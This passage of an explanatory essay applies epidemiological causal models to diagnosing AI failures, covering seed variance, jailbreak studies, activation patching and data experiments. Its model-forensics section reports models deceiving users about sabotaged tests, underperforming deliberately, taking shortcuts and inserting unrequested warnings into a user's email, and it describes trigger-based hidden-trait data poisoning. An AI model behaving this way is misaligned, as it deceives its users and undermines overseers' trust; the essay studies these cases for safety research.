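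Counting the random draw as part of the unspecified slice avoids this problem. This is reasonable because software usually picks words with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula whose output looks random but is determined by its starting number. But it has limited practical use, because small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can still change an answer.

VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, instead build chance into the model. As Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, explains, they add a random variable to each sufficient cause, which settles whether it really is sufficient on a given occasion. For the airline, this gives

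*failure = (A and B and C and R₁) or (A and B and D and R₂) or (A and E and F and R₃),*

where A to F are the six factors from before and each R is either true or false on each attempt.

Suppose R₁ is true 30% of the time and R₂ 20% of the time, independently of each other. In a conversation with no filter, an over-agreeable model, an insistent customer (C) and an instruction to settle (D), the chance of a wrongful refund is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Without the insistence it falls to 20%, and without the instruction to 30%. In the deterministic version, removing either one would have changed nothing. So randomness can make redundancy less of an obstacle, because a developer who removes one of two overlapping causes may see the failure rate fall. How far it falls depends on whether R₁ and R₂ are independent, which an investigator should not assume for a language model.

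VanderWeele and Robins also show that evidence strong enough to establish a sufficient-cause interaction in the deterministic model establishes one in the stochastic model too, so randomness is not a good reason to stop using causal pies.

Randomness does make single incidents harder to explain. Suppose an investigator replays the conversation in which a customer got a refund, starting from the same point, and gets 300 refunds in 1,000 attempts. With the instruction deleted, there are 100. The instruction raises the rate, but this customer might have got a refund anyway. Beckers treats the outcomes under different conditions as independent once a causal model includes every cause, which gives a 90% chance that the customer would not have got a refund without the instruction. If instead every random draw that produces a refund without the instruction also produces one with it, the instruction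 was needed for only 200 of the 300 refunds, and the chance is 67%. The two rates alone are not enough to determine which figure is right.

Even so, investigators can edit a transcript and rerun it, an advantage epidemiologists lack. The rerun requires restoring the same weights, prompt, earlier messages and tool results. If the fare-rule lookup failed in the original conversation but works in the rerun, the refund may disappear for that reason, and the investigator may wrongly attribute the change to the edit.

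### Doses and thresholds

Rothman's model also treats each component as either present or absent. Rothman and Greenland consider *smoking* too vague to be a component because it doesn't specify what kind of smoke people inhaled, how they inhaled it, how often, or for how many years. "Old transcripts in the training data" is also too vague, since the transcripts could make up 1% of the data or half of it.

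*General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2013) also uses yes-or-no factors. To apply it, an investigator has to divide the dose into levels, for example by making "more than 30% old transcripts" the component. The choice of cut-off can determine the result. If wrongful refunds appear only above 30%, a comparison of 1% with 10% will find no effect, and a comparison of 40% with 60% may find none either. A developer who cuts the share from 60% to 40% and sees no improvement could wrongly conclude that the transcripts are harmless.

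There may also be no single dose curve. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), raising the share of one kind of pretraining data barely changed how widely misalignment spread from an easy task, but increased its spread from a hard one.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies with Continuous Exposures and Binary Outcomes* (2024) describes an epidemiological measure for thresholds, which counts the cases that had more than a chosen dose and would not have occurred without any exposure. The count is easy to interpret only if exposure never prevents the outcome. That may not be true of the old transcripts, which could also contain examples of staff refusing refunds.

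The amount of training is a dose too. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code for about 40 steps and tested them along the way. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 without becoming statistically significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. It became significantly more misaligned soon afterwards. For Qwen3-235B, the last step with no significant difference was 24 in one run and 12 in another. A larger test might have detected differences earlier.

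A threshold can also be an artefact of training only one model at each dose. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on problems longer than those in training. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group, depending on the random choices made in training. With one model per size, the curve can jump if a larger model happens to land in the high group, even though size may only change the probability of landing there.

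### One trained model is a sample of one

The comparison is hardest to make for causes in training. A developer can replay a conversation a thousand times, but may have pretrained the model only once. To test whether some of the data caused a failure, the developer has to train another model without that data. The new model will also differ by chance, because each training run has a seed, a number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the data.

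Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers took 25 pretraining datasets, used three models pretrained on each with different seeds, and gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models, which they tested on 3,212 jailbreaks. They then checked whether the same prompts worked on different models:

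| What the two models share | Correlation between the prompts that work on them |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

So the particular run affected *which* jailbreaks worked far more than the data did. The data had the largest effect on *how often* they worked, accounting for 49% of the variation between models, although the uncertainty range is wide (12% to 70%). An investigator could therefore attribute the same weakness to the data or to chance in the run, depending on how they define the failure.

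One model per dataset is not enough to compare even the overall rate. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked them incorrectly 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset. Recording the seed does not solve the problem either. They repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the resulting models were only slightly more alike (0.844) than models with different seeds (0.814). Tiny differences in the hardware's calculations were enough to produce a different model.

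These models had only a billion parameters (weights), and some results for larger models vary less. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and its average score varied by only half a point. But the technique's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit. A failure that appears only on certain prompts seems more like the grammar test than the average score.

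Schreiber and Goldstein's results also varied between runs. Two of their 12 open models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three did with only one. Those three look more consistent in their raw scores, which moved in the same direction with both seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger difference was significant.

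The usual remedy is to repeat training with the unchanged recipe before crediting a change in the recipe for a different result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring one object twice to learn a ruler's precision. Its repeat training runs varied about twice as much as the usual error bar, which covers only sampling, would suggest.

If repeating pretraining costs too much for a large model, a developer can still fine-tune the same pretrained model several times, with and without the suspect data. The 0.984 correlation suggests that chance differences between such models will often be small, at least for jailbreaks. The result would apply only to that pretrained model, because the same data might do more or less harm to the next one.

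## Testing one factor at a time

Once investigators have settled what counts as a failure and which cases to compare, they can test the factors they suspect. A *removal test* starts with a case in which the failure occurs. The investigator replays the case many times to measure the failure rate, then removes one factor, keeps everything else fixed, and replays the case again to see whether the rate falls. In an *insertion test*, the investigator adds one factor to a case without the failure and checks whether the failure appears.

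In a removal test at the airline, investigators might take a conversation that ended in a wrongful refund and rewrite the customer's messages to make the same request without insisting. If the refunds stop, the insistence was needed in that conversation. It may not be needed in others, where the instruction to settle complaints could have the same effect. In an insertion test, investigators might add that instruction to the system prompt for a conversation with a patient customer. If refunds appear, the instruction was enough to produce them in combination with the over-agreeable model and the missing filter, which were already in place.

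Because a chatbot's answers vary, the investigator also needs a rule for deciding when removing a factor has made a difference. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use a simple rule to test whether a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion, influenced a model's answer. They collect one answer with the suggestion in the prompt and four without it. They count the suggestion as influential if the original answer matches it and at most one of the other four does. They count it as not influential if the original answer doesn't match, or if at least three of the other four match anyway. They leave the remaining cases unscored. Four repeats are enough only for clear cases. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time without any suggestion, and the original answer matches, the rule produces each of its three outcomes about equally often.

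### Pairs of factors that a test can miss

Both tests can miss real causes when factors work in pairs. The old transcripts and the lookup error are an AND pair, because the AEF refunds need both. The customer's insistence and the instruction to settle are an OR pair, because either is enough if the model is over-agreeable. The table assumes there is no filter and no other combination is complete.

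| Factors present | AND pair: transcripts, lookup error | OR pair: insistence, instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No refund | No refund |
| Only the transcripts, or only the insistence | No refund | Refund |
| Only the lookup error, or only the instruction | No refund | Refund |
| Both | Refund | Refund |

A removal test starts from the bottom row. Removing either member of the AND pair stops the refunds, so the investigator can identify both. Removing either member of the OR pair changes nothing, because the other is still there, and the investigator may conclude that neither matters. An insertion test starts from the top row. Adding either member of the OR pair produces a refund, but adding only one member of the AND pair does nothing.

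Investigators who remove factors one after another, without putting them back, can make a different mistake. Suppose the airline deletes the instruction, sees no improvement and leaves it out while testing the next factor. It then removes the insistence, the refunds stop, and it reports that insistent customers were the root cause. If it had tested the factors in the opposite order, it would have blamed the instruction.

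Chance makes a redundant cause easier to notice, but a removal test still understates its effect. In the earlier example with random outcomes, removing the insistence from a conversation with both factors lowers the refund rate by 24 percentage points, while adding it to a conversation with neither raises the rate by 30. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (2010) describes the same bias in epidemiology. When some people acquire the components of more than one sufficient cause, a study may underestimate an exposure's effect whichever measure it uses, and a true cause can even appear not to be a cause.

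Redundant causes can act at different times. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks arrive together, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can, philosophers call it preemption. In the earlier example of a refund that came in the third message instead of the tenth, the customer's insistence may have preempted a slower cause, such as the instruction to settle. A removal test would detect this only if the investigator recorded when refunds occur.

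Running both tests is better than running one, but even together they miss some causes. Suppose a conversation has an over-agreeable model, an insistent customer, old transcripts and a failed lookup, so that ABC and AEF are both complete. Removing any one of these four factors leaves one combination intact. If the investigator starts with all four absent and adds one, neither combination is complete. Neither test therefore identifies any of the four factors, although together the factors account for the refund, given the missing filter. The investigator would have to change several factors at once to see this.

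### Copying activations between runs

Researchers who look for causes inside a neural network have the same problem. One of their main methods is *activation patching*. Activations are the numbers the network's components compute while processing an input. The researcher runs the model on two slightly different prompts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. In Mueller's example, the prompts are "The manager" and "The managers", which should be followed by "is" and "are". If copying a component's activation from the plural run into the singular run makes "are" more likely, that component affects the choice of verb.

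In noising, researchers copy a component's activations from a run on an altered prompt into the original run. This disrupts the original behaviour, so it works like a removal test. Denoising copies in the other direction and works like an insertion test, because it checks whether one component can restore the behaviour.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reported that three methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour could not find both inputs to an OR pair. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) then found, as in the table above, that noising identifies both members of an AND pair and denoising identifies both members of an OR pair. Mueller recommended using both noising and denoising. Mueller also wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and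 that components with similar effects usually add to each other, so each one is still detectable.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the advice into a procedure that runs both kinds of patching and compares the connections each identifies. Connections that only noising identifies belong to AND pairs or larger groups, and those that only denoising identifies belong to OR groups. Connections that both identify contribute separately, and their effects add up. This avoids testing every combination of connections, which quickly becomes impossible as their number grows.

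They tried it on GPT-2 Small, an old language model, with tasks such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Removing one connection from an AND group did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one from an OR group did very little. Some of this was bound to happen, because they had classified connections as OR partly because noising missed them. Less predictably, OR groups almost always joined connections with the same function, as if they were backups for one another, while AND groups joined connections with different functions.

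Chen and colleagues also repeated the searches with different random seeds, and the results varied more when the searches used only noising than when they used both directions. When two connections are interchangeable, a noising search may keep one and discard the other, depending on its order or starting values. Two teams could therefore examine the same network with the same method and report different causes. The practical gain from using both directions is still modest. The combined method reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as noising alone, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

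### When later components compensate

Disabling a component can have a surprisingly small effect because later components make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In 2023 they described "backup heads", which take over when other components stop working, and the "Hydra effect", named after the monster that regrew its heads. Mueller treats both as preemption, since the backup contributes only when the main component is disabled.

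Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They think the compensating components were already counteracting the main one, and that disabling it merely ends this effect. To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer. They varied the strength of these neurons' signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), rather than just switching the neurons off.

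A backup that switches on after damage should contribute little until the signal becomes weak enough, and then start to rise. A component that always opposes the signal should change steadily, along a straight line:

*contribution = baseline + γ × λ.*

A component with a negative γ works against the main neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the components' contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

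Suppose the main neurons add 6 points to the model's preference for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 2, for a net of 4. Removing the signal reduces both contributions to zero, so the preference falls by 4 points. This drop correctly measures the neurons' net effect, but a researcher who read it as their direct contribution would underestimate that contribution by a third. The error would occur even though there is no second sufficient cause to replace the neurons.

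Ahmad and colleagues argue that this one mechanism explains self-repair. Their evidence is good for the components that fit the line but seems too narrow for such a general claim. It comes from one true-or-false task and one task on GPT-2 Small, where three of the ten components they could test did not fit. They also chose the 81 components because these were connected with words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may make up a smaller share of components elsewhere.

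Other kinds of network show self-repair too. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing parts of an image model with disturbances of the same size, and found that compensation depends on what the removed part computed, not on the size of the disturbance. In models that make predictions from tables of data, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that performance often recovered in the layers after a skipped one. In one of these models, TabPFN(2.5), performance typically did not recover when the skipped layer was early. So an investigator cannot apply one standard correction to every removal test.

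### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined causation in a way that handles redundancy. Roughly, a factor can be an *actual cause* of an event if the event depends on it when some other factors are held at altered values. In the conversation with both an insistent customer and an instruction to settle, the refund depends on the insistence once the investigator removes the instruction, so the insistence is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the instruction. Neither is a cause on Mackie's account or on Rothman and Greenland's. Halpern and Pearl's definition limits which values may be altered, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause.

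Later versions reach a similar result by changing several factors at once. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, define an actual cause as a minimal set of factors whose change alters the outcome while everything else stays as it was. They also call each member of the set a cause. A factor's *degree of responsibility* is

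*1 ÷ (number of factors in the smallest such set that contains it),*

or 0 if no such set contains it.

Either adding a filter or using a less agreeable model would have prevented the refund in that conversation, so the missing filter and the model's agreeableness each have a degree of 1. The insistence and the instruction each have a degree of ½, because the airline would have to remove both. The old transcripts have a degree of 0, because the lookup worked. In the conversation where ABC and AEF were both complete, the four factors that the removal and insertion tests missed each have a degree of ½. These numbers are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. They describe a single event, so they don't measure how often a factor causes failures.

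In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to simulated cars steered by neural networks. In their main example, a car crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, and no smaller subset of them is. Yet the car still crashes when only obstacle 3 is removed from the full track, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, although those two alone would not cause it.

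They call a minimal set that reproduces the crash a "sufficient explanation", which corresponds to one of Rothman's pies. Their "necessary explanation" is a minimal set whose removal prevents the crash. There may be several such sets, and a set need not contain any necessary cause in Rothman's sense. Sufficient explanations are useful to an engineer who wants more examples of a crash, and necessary ones to an engineer who wants to prevent it.

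Finding these sets by trying them in order of size took between 159 and 3,169 simulator runs, depending on the track, with 15 to 19 obstacles. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues reduced this to between 52 and 2,305 by first estimating each obstacle's responsibility from random changes. Their method assumes that the same track always gives the same result. To use it on a chatbot, an investigator would first have to divide the prompt, the tools and the model into separate factors, then repeat each test several times because the same input can give different results.

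Obstacles can also be moved slightly instead of removed. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues therefore weight responsibility by how far a change departs from the original scene, which guided the search better than treating all changes equally. This could also help with prompts, since softening one word of an instruction is a smaller change than deleting all of it.

### Model forensics

In model forensics, researchers try to find out why a model did something that looks like deliberate misconduct. For example, a coding agent that deletes a monitoring program might be trying to escape oversight, or it might have mistaken the program for unused code. *Model Incrimination* proposes a two-step protocol. Investigators first form hypotheses by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. They then test those hypotheses by changing the prompt or the environment.

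The paper applies this to six simulated tasks in which models do something concerning. A related post by Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the AI safety training programme MATS, describes cases of whistleblowing, deception about sabotaged tests, cheating through shortcuts and deliberate underperformance. In one case, the model Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors for money. While reading the company's files, it finds a legal review showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, uses the product for mass surveillance. It adds a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

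Replacing the surveillance material with something mundane reduced this rate to 0%. The material was therefore necessary in this setting, but it combined ethical, legal and financial problems, any of which might have mattered. Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%. Several other changes, such as removing the legal concerns, each changed the rate by roughly 10 percentage points, and it fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several major factors together. An investigator who stopped after removing the ethical content could fairly call it the largest single factor, but more than half of the warnings would have remained without it.

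Some factors seemed to matter only after stronger ones had been removed. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% when several other factors had been removed. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because with 100 runs of each version, a 5-point gap would be only about one standard error.

A change to the environment can also alter more than the investigator intends. The model added warnings in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, 29% when it went to a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake matters, since a model acting only on ethics should warn everyone at more similar rates. That is plausible, but the recipients also differ in what they already know about the company and what they would normally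 expect to receive from it, so the test does not isolate the effect of financial stake.

Asking a model for its reasons is not a reliable substitute for testing each factor. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons for its warnings, but the one it mentioned most did not have the largest measured effect. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in eleven leading models. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of them acknowledged its influence in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also said it was influenced by 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

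The chain of thought can be tested like any other factor. DeepSeek R1 deceived users about a sabotaged test, apparently to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers wrote into its history. According to a reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?*, a post about these investigations, removing sentences about the model's identity from its reasoning lowered the deception rate from 46.9% to 33%. So those sentences probably contributed, but most of the deception did not depend on them.

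*Model Incrimination* reports some firmer conclusions, for example that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer options that require less effort. It is less clear whether the model recognises that it is going against the user's wishes. The researchers found no good evidence that it does, but other features of their tests could have hidden such evidence. Nobody has an independent record of why a model acted, so the researchers rely on agreement between different kinds of experiment.

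The tasks may also be misleading. Gerson and Aditya warn in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that test environments can be contrived in many ways, and that several motives could often produce the same action. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception, sycophancy and similar failures need stronger evidence before companies or regulators base decisions on them.

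Aditya and Gerson say they can sometimes find a simple decisive factor when there is one, but more complex cases are much harder. If other investigators have the same experience and tend to publish the cases they solve, published investigations will make single root causes look more common than they are.

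## Testing factors together for interaction

Removing or adding one factor at a time can miss causes that work in pairs. A two-by-two experiment avoids this by measuring the failure rate with neither factor, with each one alone and with both. Epidemiologists write these four rates as *p00*, *p10*, *p01* and *p11*. The first and second digits show whether the first and second factors are present (1) or absent (0).

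Suppose another airline doesn't know the causal pies for its chatbot's failures, and it tests the effects of old transcripts in the fine-tuning data and a failed fare-rule lookup together. The rates below come from a medical example in VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014).

| Share of conversations with a wrongful refund | Lookup works | Lookup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without old transcripts | p00 = 2% | p01 = 5% |
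| Model trained with old transcripts | p10 = 4% | p11 = 10% |

Alone, the transcripts add 2 percentage points to the failure rate and the lookup error adds 3. If these effects simply added up, the two together would add 5 points, but they add 8. The additive interaction contrast measures the excess:

*p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 10 − 4 − 5 + 2 = 3 points.*

Redundant causes tend to make the contrast negative. In the earlier example with random outcomes, the contrast for the insistent customer and the instruction to settle is 44 − 30 − 20 + 0 = −6 points.

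### Differences or ratios

An investigator could compare ratios instead. The transcripts alone double the refund rate, from 2% to 4%, and the lookup error alone multiplies it by 2.5. Together they multiply it by 5, which is 2 × 2.5. So the two factors interact on the additive scale but not on the multiplicative one.

VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Readers therefore learn little from a report that two factors "interact" unless it specifies the scale.

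The additive scale is the right one for counting preventable failures. Suppose the airline runs both versions of the model, and its engineers have time to prevent 1,000 lookup errors. Preventing them in the model trained without the transcripts lowers the refund rate in those conversations from 5% to 2%, which prevents 30 refunds. Preventing them in the model trained with the transcripts lowers the rate from 10% to 4%, which prevents 60. The rate falls by a factor of 2.5 in both cases, so the engineers couldn't use that ratio to decide which model to start with.

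Comparing ratios can even lead to the wrong choice. In lung cancer data used by VanderWeele and Knol, the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Asbestos multiplied the risk by about 6 among non-smokers and by less than 5 among smokers. But it added about 36 cases per 1,000 smokers and only about 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology favours the additive scale, partly because it helps identify where prevention is possible.

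Researchers often report interaction on the multiplicative scale anyway, because standard software for logistic regression, a common way to analyse yes-or-no outcomes, produces it automatically. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, 61% of which looked at how effects varied or interacted, but only one reported an additive measure. An investigator who runs logistic regression on a chatbot's logs will also get the multiplicative measure by default.

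Another weakness of logs is that nobody assigned the factors. Suppose the airline deletes the instruction to settle from a random half of conversations, and finds that this prevents more refunds among insistent customers than among others. It can use this result to decide where to delete the instruction first, but not to conclude that calming customers down would weaken the instruction's effect, because insistent customers may differ in other ways, such as having more expensive tickets. VanderWeele and Knol give a similar example of a drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour because that colour is associated with a gene. Dyeing someone's hair would not change how well the drug works. To learn what happens when both factors change, the investigator has to set both, for example by also rewriting the customers' messages.

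### Tests for a shared sufficient cause

A positive contrast does not show that any single pie contains both factors. Some pie must contain both if a conversation ends in a refund when the transcripts and the lookup error are both present, but would not with only one of them. When both are present, some pie must be complete. If that pie did not contain the lookup error, it would stay complete after engineers repaired the tool, and the refund would still go out. The same reasoning applies to the transcripts, so the pie contains both. Two factors that belong to the same pie have a *sufficient-cause interaction*.

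Investigators usually cannot identify these conversations individually, but the failure rates can prove that some exist. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, derived a test that works even if the factors sometimes prevent the outcome. A sufficient-cause interaction must exist if

*p11 − p10 − p01 > 0.*

The proof lists every way a conversation could respond to the two factors. Each of the four combinations of factors either leads to a refund or does not, which gives 16 response types. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) credits Greenland and Poole with working out how these types correspond to nine kinds of pie. For each of the two factors, a pie can require its presence, require its absence or not involve it, which gives nine kinds. The test ignores the outcome when both factors are absent,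 so eight rows cover all 16 types. In the table, 1 means a refund and 0 means no refund.

| Both factors | First only | Second only | Both − first − second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | **0** | **0** | **+1** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quantity *p11 − p10 − p01* is the average of the last column over all conversations. Only the fourth row has a positive value in that column, and that value is 1, so the share of conversations in that row must be at least as large as the average. At this airline the average is 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 percentage point, so in at least 1% of conversations the refund would occur with both factors present but not with either one alone.

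If neither factor ever prevents a refund, a more sensitive test is available, as VanderWeele and Robins (2006) explain in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*. The ordinary additive contrast is then enough:

*p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 > 0.*

Under this assumption, only six of the 16 types are possible. Conversations that end in a refund with or without the factors now count as 0 instead of −1, because the test adds *p00* back. Only the type that needs both factors counts as +1, so the airline's contrast of 3 points would mean that at least 3% of conversations are of this type.

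The assumption has to hold for every conversation, and the data cannot confirm it. VanderWeele and Knol think it plausible that smoking never prevents lung cancer, but not that alcohol never prevents a stroke. Suppose the model trained without the transcripts offers some customers a refund when the lookup works, but hands them over to staff, who refuse the refund, when the lookup fails. The model trained with the transcripts offers those customers a refund either way. Each of these conversations would count as 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1 in the second test, although no pie needs both factors. The first test would correctly count each as 0.

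Both tests can confirm that a pie containing both factors exists but can't rule it out. If *p11* had been 9% instead of 10%, the first test would have given exactly zero, even though such a pie might still have existed, with its contribution offset by conversations that count as −1.

Some interactions easily pass the first test. In a study of diarrhoeal disease that VanderWeele and Knol discuss, rotavirus alone multiplied the risk by 2.63 and the parasite *Giardia* alone by 1.13, but the two together multiplied it by 10.72. Dividing the risks in the first test by *p00* gives 10.72 − 2.63 − 1.13 = 6.96, far above zero.

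Two factors can pass the first test without acting on each other. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that needs two independent stages. One factor raises the chance of the first stage from 1% to 2%, and the other raises the chance of the second from 1% to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second and 0.10% with both. These risks pass the test, although each factor affects only its own stage. The same is true of a chatbot's over-agreeable training and missing filter. The training makes the model draft more wrongful refunds, and the missing filter lets them through.

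### Two harmless datasets

The experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) suit these tests well because the researchers could include or leave out each set of training data. Earlier research had found subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. Clarke and colleagues told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers. Each request included the name Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German words.

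They then collected similar lists from the same model without the German instruction, using requests with other names or none. They call the first set "poisoned" and the second "clean", but nothing here is harmful, so we can call them "special" and "ordinary". Finally, they fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "Tell me a short story."

A model fine-tuned on 5,000 special lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael, and 0% of the time on control prompts with other names or no name. Models trained only on ordinary lists also gave no German answers, in runs with 30,000 and with a million lists. The first test therefore gives

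*72 − 0 − 0 = 72 points.*

Some sufficient cause must include both the special and the ordinary lists, along with the name in the user's prompt. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* extends the test to any number of factors by taking the rate when all are present and subtracting the rate after each one is removed on its own. Removing the special lists, the ordinary lists or the name each gives 0%, so the result is again 72 points. An insertion test that added only the special lists would have found no effect.

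Longer training does not explain the result, although the larger mixture did involve more training steps. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 special lists for as many steps as the largest mixture, the rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 special lists and no ordinary ones, the rate never exceeded 4%.

They found the same pattern in two experiments without subliminal learning. In one, they fine-tuned models to answer requests from "Michael" with bird names that Audubon used in *Birds of America* (1838) but that have since gone out of use. In the ordinary examples, other people made the requests and the answers were names from the same book that are still in use. The trait was answering general questions as if it were the 19th century.

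In the other experiment, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The special examples were images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The ordinary examples were the same digits with no patch and the right labels. The trait was reading other digits (5, 6, 8 and 9) as 7 when they had the patch.

| Experiment | Trait after special examples only | Trait after both | After both, but without the name or patch in the test |
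|---|---|---|---|
| German numbers, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Digits | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The bird result comfortably passes the first test, since models trained only on ordinary names showed the trait at most 4.9% of the time. But the 71.9% is probably too high. Another language model judged the answers, and when the researchers hand-checked 220 answers it had marked positive in runs with a different model, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. Multiplying 71.9% by 55.5% gives about 40%, which is still well above 8.1% and 4.9% combined. The digit result fails the test only if a network trained without special examples reads more than half of the patched digits as 7, which seems very unlikely.

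Clarke and colleagues also found a smaller effect of this kind with misaligned answers. This is a case of conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only when the prompt resembles its training data.

### Which data is the root cause?

Both sets of lists are equally necessary in this sufficient cause, so the tests do not support blaming the special lists alone. Most people would probably blame those lists because they came from the model that had been told to answer in German.

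Woodward's idea of specificity gives a better reason to single out the special lists. When Clarke and colleagues told the first model to answer in Spanish or French instead, the fine-tuned models answered Michael in that language, though less often. Changing the special lists therefore changes which language the model uses, while the ordinary lists only affect whether it uses that language. So it seems fair to single out the special lists, as long as we also report that they had no effect alone.

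The other component is also more specific than "ordinary data". It is something like "enough lists of numbers without the name Michael". When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the ordinary lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. Replacing half lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers to those instructions came from.

### Why the effect rises and then falls

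Clarke and colleagues also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was special. The rate of German answers was 0% with no special lists, rose to 58.7% when 30% were special, and fell to 0% when all were special. The exact peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate was only 36.7% at a 30% share and was highest at a 35% share.

This could easily mislead an investigator who expects more of a harmful ingredient to do more harm. If they compared models trained on 30% and 100% special lists, they would see the German answers vanish as the suspected cause increased. But when the total number of lists is fixed, each extra special list replaces an ordinary one, so the comparison changes two factors at once.

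Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. Their formula has one input for the task of continuing numbers and another for the name. In the special lists these always occur together, so the data cannot show which one goes with the trait. The penalty favours the task because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller coefficient. Ordinary questions contain the name but not the task, so the model answers them in English. Ordinary lists add examples of the task without the trait, so the fit then links the trait to the name instead.

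The predicted share of the trait that passes to the new model is

*L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)].*

Here *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of special and ordinary examples, and *q* runs from 0 if the ordinary data are unrelated to the task to 1 if they are of the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* are the strengths of the penalty on the task and on the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), the formula gives the following:

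| Special lists | Other data | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 3% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 ordinary lists | 76% | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 ordinary lists | 81% | 58.7% |
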